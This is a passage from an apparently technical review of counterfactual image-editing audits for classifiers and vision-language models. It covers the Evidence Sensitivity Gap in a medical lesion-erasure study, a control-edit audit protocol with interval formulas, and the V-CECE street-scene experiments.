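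Some of the cited edits also failed. Three annotators compared edited pictures with the originals, and a majority saw the intended shift in persuasiveness in 131 of 175 pairs (74.9%). Failed edits usually make a real effect look smaller. Results also depended on the editor. When FLUX.1 Kontext replaced Qwen-Image-Edit, the figure for one version of Gemma 3 rose from 56.4% to 67.3%, a change more than half as large as the average corrected effect. The control edits therefore need to come from the same editor as the edits they correct.

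### Erasing a lesion, or an equal patch beside it

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, matches the control edit much more closely. Gurram tests whether models' answers to questions such as "Is there a polyp?" depend on the image or on the question's suggestion that there probably is one. The images are from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed set of CT and MRI scans, and specialists had already outlined the lesions.

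The program widens a lesion's outline by five pixels and fills the area with plausible tissue, using an inpainting tool called LaMa. This is the erasure, $E$. For the control, $C$, it moves the same outline to a random place elsewhere on the tissue and fills it with the same tool, leaving the lesion untouched. The two pictures have an edit of the same shape and size, but only one still has its lesion. The Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) compares the answers:

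$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{absent or refer} \mid E) - P(\text{absent or refer} \mid C),$$

where "refer" means passing the case to a doctor. Subtracting the rate for the unedited picture, $O$, from both terms changes nothing:

$$\text{ESG} = \big[P(\cdot \mid E) - P(\cdot \mid O)\big] - \big[P(\cdot \mid C) - P(\cdot \mid O)\big].$$

The ESG is the average effect of erasing the lesion minus the average effect of the control edit, with the answer counted as 0 or 1 instead of a continuous score.

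The main test used 219 pictures with lesions, and the table below shows some of the results. The middle column is calculated from the other two. Its values are upper limits, because a model's output could also be a request for a clearer picture.

| Model | Reports the erased lesion | Denies or refers after control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 9.6% | 14.6% | 0.758 |
| gemini-4-argon | 41.1% | 11.9% | 0.470 |
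| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 13.2% | 0.329 |
| gpt-6-astra | 58.9% | 10.5% | 0.306 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 61.6% | 11.5% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5% | 79.9% | 0.146 |

Nine leading commercial models still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. Gurram trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erasures and control edits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the fewest erased lesions of all, but only because it reported almost nothing, missing most of the lesions that were still there. The control edits are necessary to detect this failure.

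Gurram also tried twelve changes to the training or the system and 270 rules for turning outputs into answers. Many made the answers more useful by the study's scoring by moving the threshold for reporting a lesion, but none made the models reliably better at telling an erased lesion from an intact one. An auditor who has only yes-or-no answers could easily mistake a threshold shift for a change in the model's ability to tell the two apart.

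### Traces of the tool and the place

A model can also learn to associate editing with the absence of a lesion. Gurram trained one version on erasures without control edits, and it reached an ESG of 0.708 on the main test, close to MedScope-4B's. Gurram then tested it on 125 pictures edited away from the lesion with TELEA, a tool not used in its training. The model reported no lesion in 43.2% of these pictures, although the lesions were intact. Adding control edits to the training reduced this rate to 16.0%, or to 23.2% in the full training recipe.

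Unfamiliar editing tools affect the commercial models too. On the same 125 cases, gemini-4-argon still reported 32.8% of the lesions after they were erased with LaMa, but only 8.8% after they were erased with TELEA. Gurram attributes the drop to the model recognising TELEA's smooth fills as edits. Testing with TELEA alone would have made the model look far more attentive to lesions than it did with LaMa.

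The control edit still differs from the erasure in its location. A model might have learned to associate an edit at the lesion's site with the lesion's absence. To test this, Gurram filled a ring of equal area starting two pixels outside the lesion. With LaMa, a version of MedScope-4B from the first training stage reported 7.7% of intact lesions as absent after a ring edit and 4.2% after an edit elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. With TELEA, the rates were 20.3% and 12.6%, which was enough to trigger a warning that Gurram had defined in advance.

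Most of the denials after TELEA ring edits came from chest X-rays. Gurram then compared the trained model with its untrained base and found that training had increased the difference between ring and distant edits by only 1.8 points. The paper concludes that training made the model more sensitive to unfamiliar edits regardless of location. That may be right, but the interval runs from −8.0 to 11.6 points, and Gurram chose the comparison after seeing the warning. The commercial models were not tested on the ring edits, so a response to location could still account for some of their ESG.

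### Whether the lesion was really gone

Two trainee doctors looked at 128 of the pictures without knowing which the program had edited, and they couldn't tell the edited pictures from the unedited ones. But they still saw a finding in 35 of their 64 readings (54.7%) of pictures with the finding erased, above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance.

This number needs a control, as the raw sensitivity in the persuasion study did. When the paper's counts are added up across scan types, the same doctors saw a finding in 23 of 64 readings (35.9%) of pictures that had no lesion to begin with. The rate after erasure, 54.7%, is 18.8 points higher. Some questions also asked about any abnormality, so a doctor could correctly answer yes because of something else in the picture. Failed erasure is probably a smaller problem than 54.7% suggests, though still a serious one. In brain scans, the doctors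 saw a finding in 8 of 14 readings after erasure and in 2 of 14 without a lesion.

A model that reports a lesion in such a picture may be right. The best evidence against the commercial models therefore comes from colonoscopy, where the doctors saw a finding in 3 of 12 readings of erased pictures and 2 of 12 readings of pictures without a lesion. In colonoscopy, the nine models together reported 45% of the 83 erased polyps and 96% of the unedited ones, while MedScope-4B reported 1% of the erased ones. Even this evidence depends on the doctors' readings of six erased pictures.

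Gurram, the study's only author, also built MedScope-4B, the model that ranked first, and used the same inpainting tool for its training and for the main test. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence than the gap between erasures and control edits in models that Gurram had no part in training. The lead persisted with tools kept out of the training, however, and Gurram published the rules for the confirmatory tests before running them, along with the code and every answer. The queries to commercial models cost $373 in total, so another group could repeat them cheaply. A larger reading study with fully qualified specialists is under way, and it would help more than testing further models.

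### A protocol for an audit

These studies suggest a procedure for measuring one attribute's effect.

1. State the population and draw the photographs from it before looking at any results. MedScope-4B's ESG was 0.95 on colonoscopy and 0.51 on chest X-rays, and it missed all 48 cases of collapsed lung in another collection, so an effect measured on one kind of picture may not carry over to another.
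2. Define the attribute, write several instructions for it and fix the wording in advance. Use at least two editors.
3. Check every edit for missing changes and for unrequested ones. An automatic check can cover all the pictures, and people who don't know the classifier's outputs should look at a sample. Report how many edits failed, because dropping them narrows the population to pictures that are easy to edit.
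4. Make a control edit of every photograph with the same editor, at the same place and of similar size.
5. Report the signed difference between the two edits with an interval, and the share of photographs on which it has the usual direction.
6. If the attribute came from a search or from the model's own explanation, measure it on fresh photographs, since selection inflates effects, as with StylEx.

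Write $x_i^{a}$ for the photograph with the attribute edited and $x_i^{c}$ for the control edit. The original's score cancels here too, as it did in the ESG, so the estimate and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\hat\Delta_a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i, \qquad D_i = f(x_i^{a}) - f(x_i^{c}), \qquad \hat\Delta_a \pm 1.96\, \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

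In an invented audit of a smile classifier on 400 clean-shaven faces, one instruction adds a beard, and the control instruction repaints the same part of the jaw without one. The beard lowers the logit by 0.50 on average and the control lowers it by 0.20, so the estimated effect is −0.30. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to −0.20, and the average effect is clearly negative. But if the differences are normally distributed, the beard lowers the score more than the control does on only 62% of the faces, which is weak support for systematic reliance. Repeating each edit with different random seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the editor and how much from real differences between faces.

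The repainted jaw controls for the editor's texture, but not for side effects that occur when the editor adds the beard, so step 3 has to check for those. A second editor helps only if it has different side effects.

Auditors usually test more than one attribute, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Gurram made 27 main comparisons and divided the usual 5% error rate by 27. For 20 attributes, the same correction raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.02. Photographs of the same person aren't independent, so the interval should come from resampling people rather than pictures.

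### Do classifiers use concepts that have names?

Text instructions can only edit things that have names, but a classifier may also respond to patterns without names. In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) test this with street scenes that a classifier labels by whether a car should stop or move. Their program lists the annotated objects in a "stop" picture and in a similar "move" picture, then finds the smallest change, made up of additions, removals and replacements, that would turn one list into the other. An inpainting model makes these edits one at a time until the classifier's label changes. Volunteers viewed the same sequences and marked where they thought the label should change.

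| Classifier | Edits until the class changed | Edits until people expected it | Pictures without visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34% |
| Swin Transformer | 6.31 | 2.25 | 57% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81% |

In one scene, a car blocks the road. After the program removed it, the volunteers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered that the driver could move. DenseNet, an ordinary image classifier, changed its answer only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models use concepts much as people do and that the ordinary classifiers largely don't.

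The difference is suggestive, but the number of edits before a flip is a poor measure of whether a classifier uses a concept. A classifier that is very confident in "stop" could respond to every removed car and still need several removals to reach the boundary. Visible errors also accumulate with each edit, so a late flip may be a response to the damage. The researchers used no control edits to separate the effect of the damage from that of the removed objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had an advantage, since the program used it to decide where to put new objects and what should fill the space behind removed ones. The survey was small, as the researchers acknowledge.

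An audit would test this more directly by removing the blocking car from several hundred scenes, repainting an equal area of each as a control, and comparing the scores. If DenseNet's score for "move" rose consistently, the classifier would be using the car, even if its answer seldom changed. If the score didn't rise, that would be evidence that the car matters little to the classifier, but it wouldn't show which features do matter.
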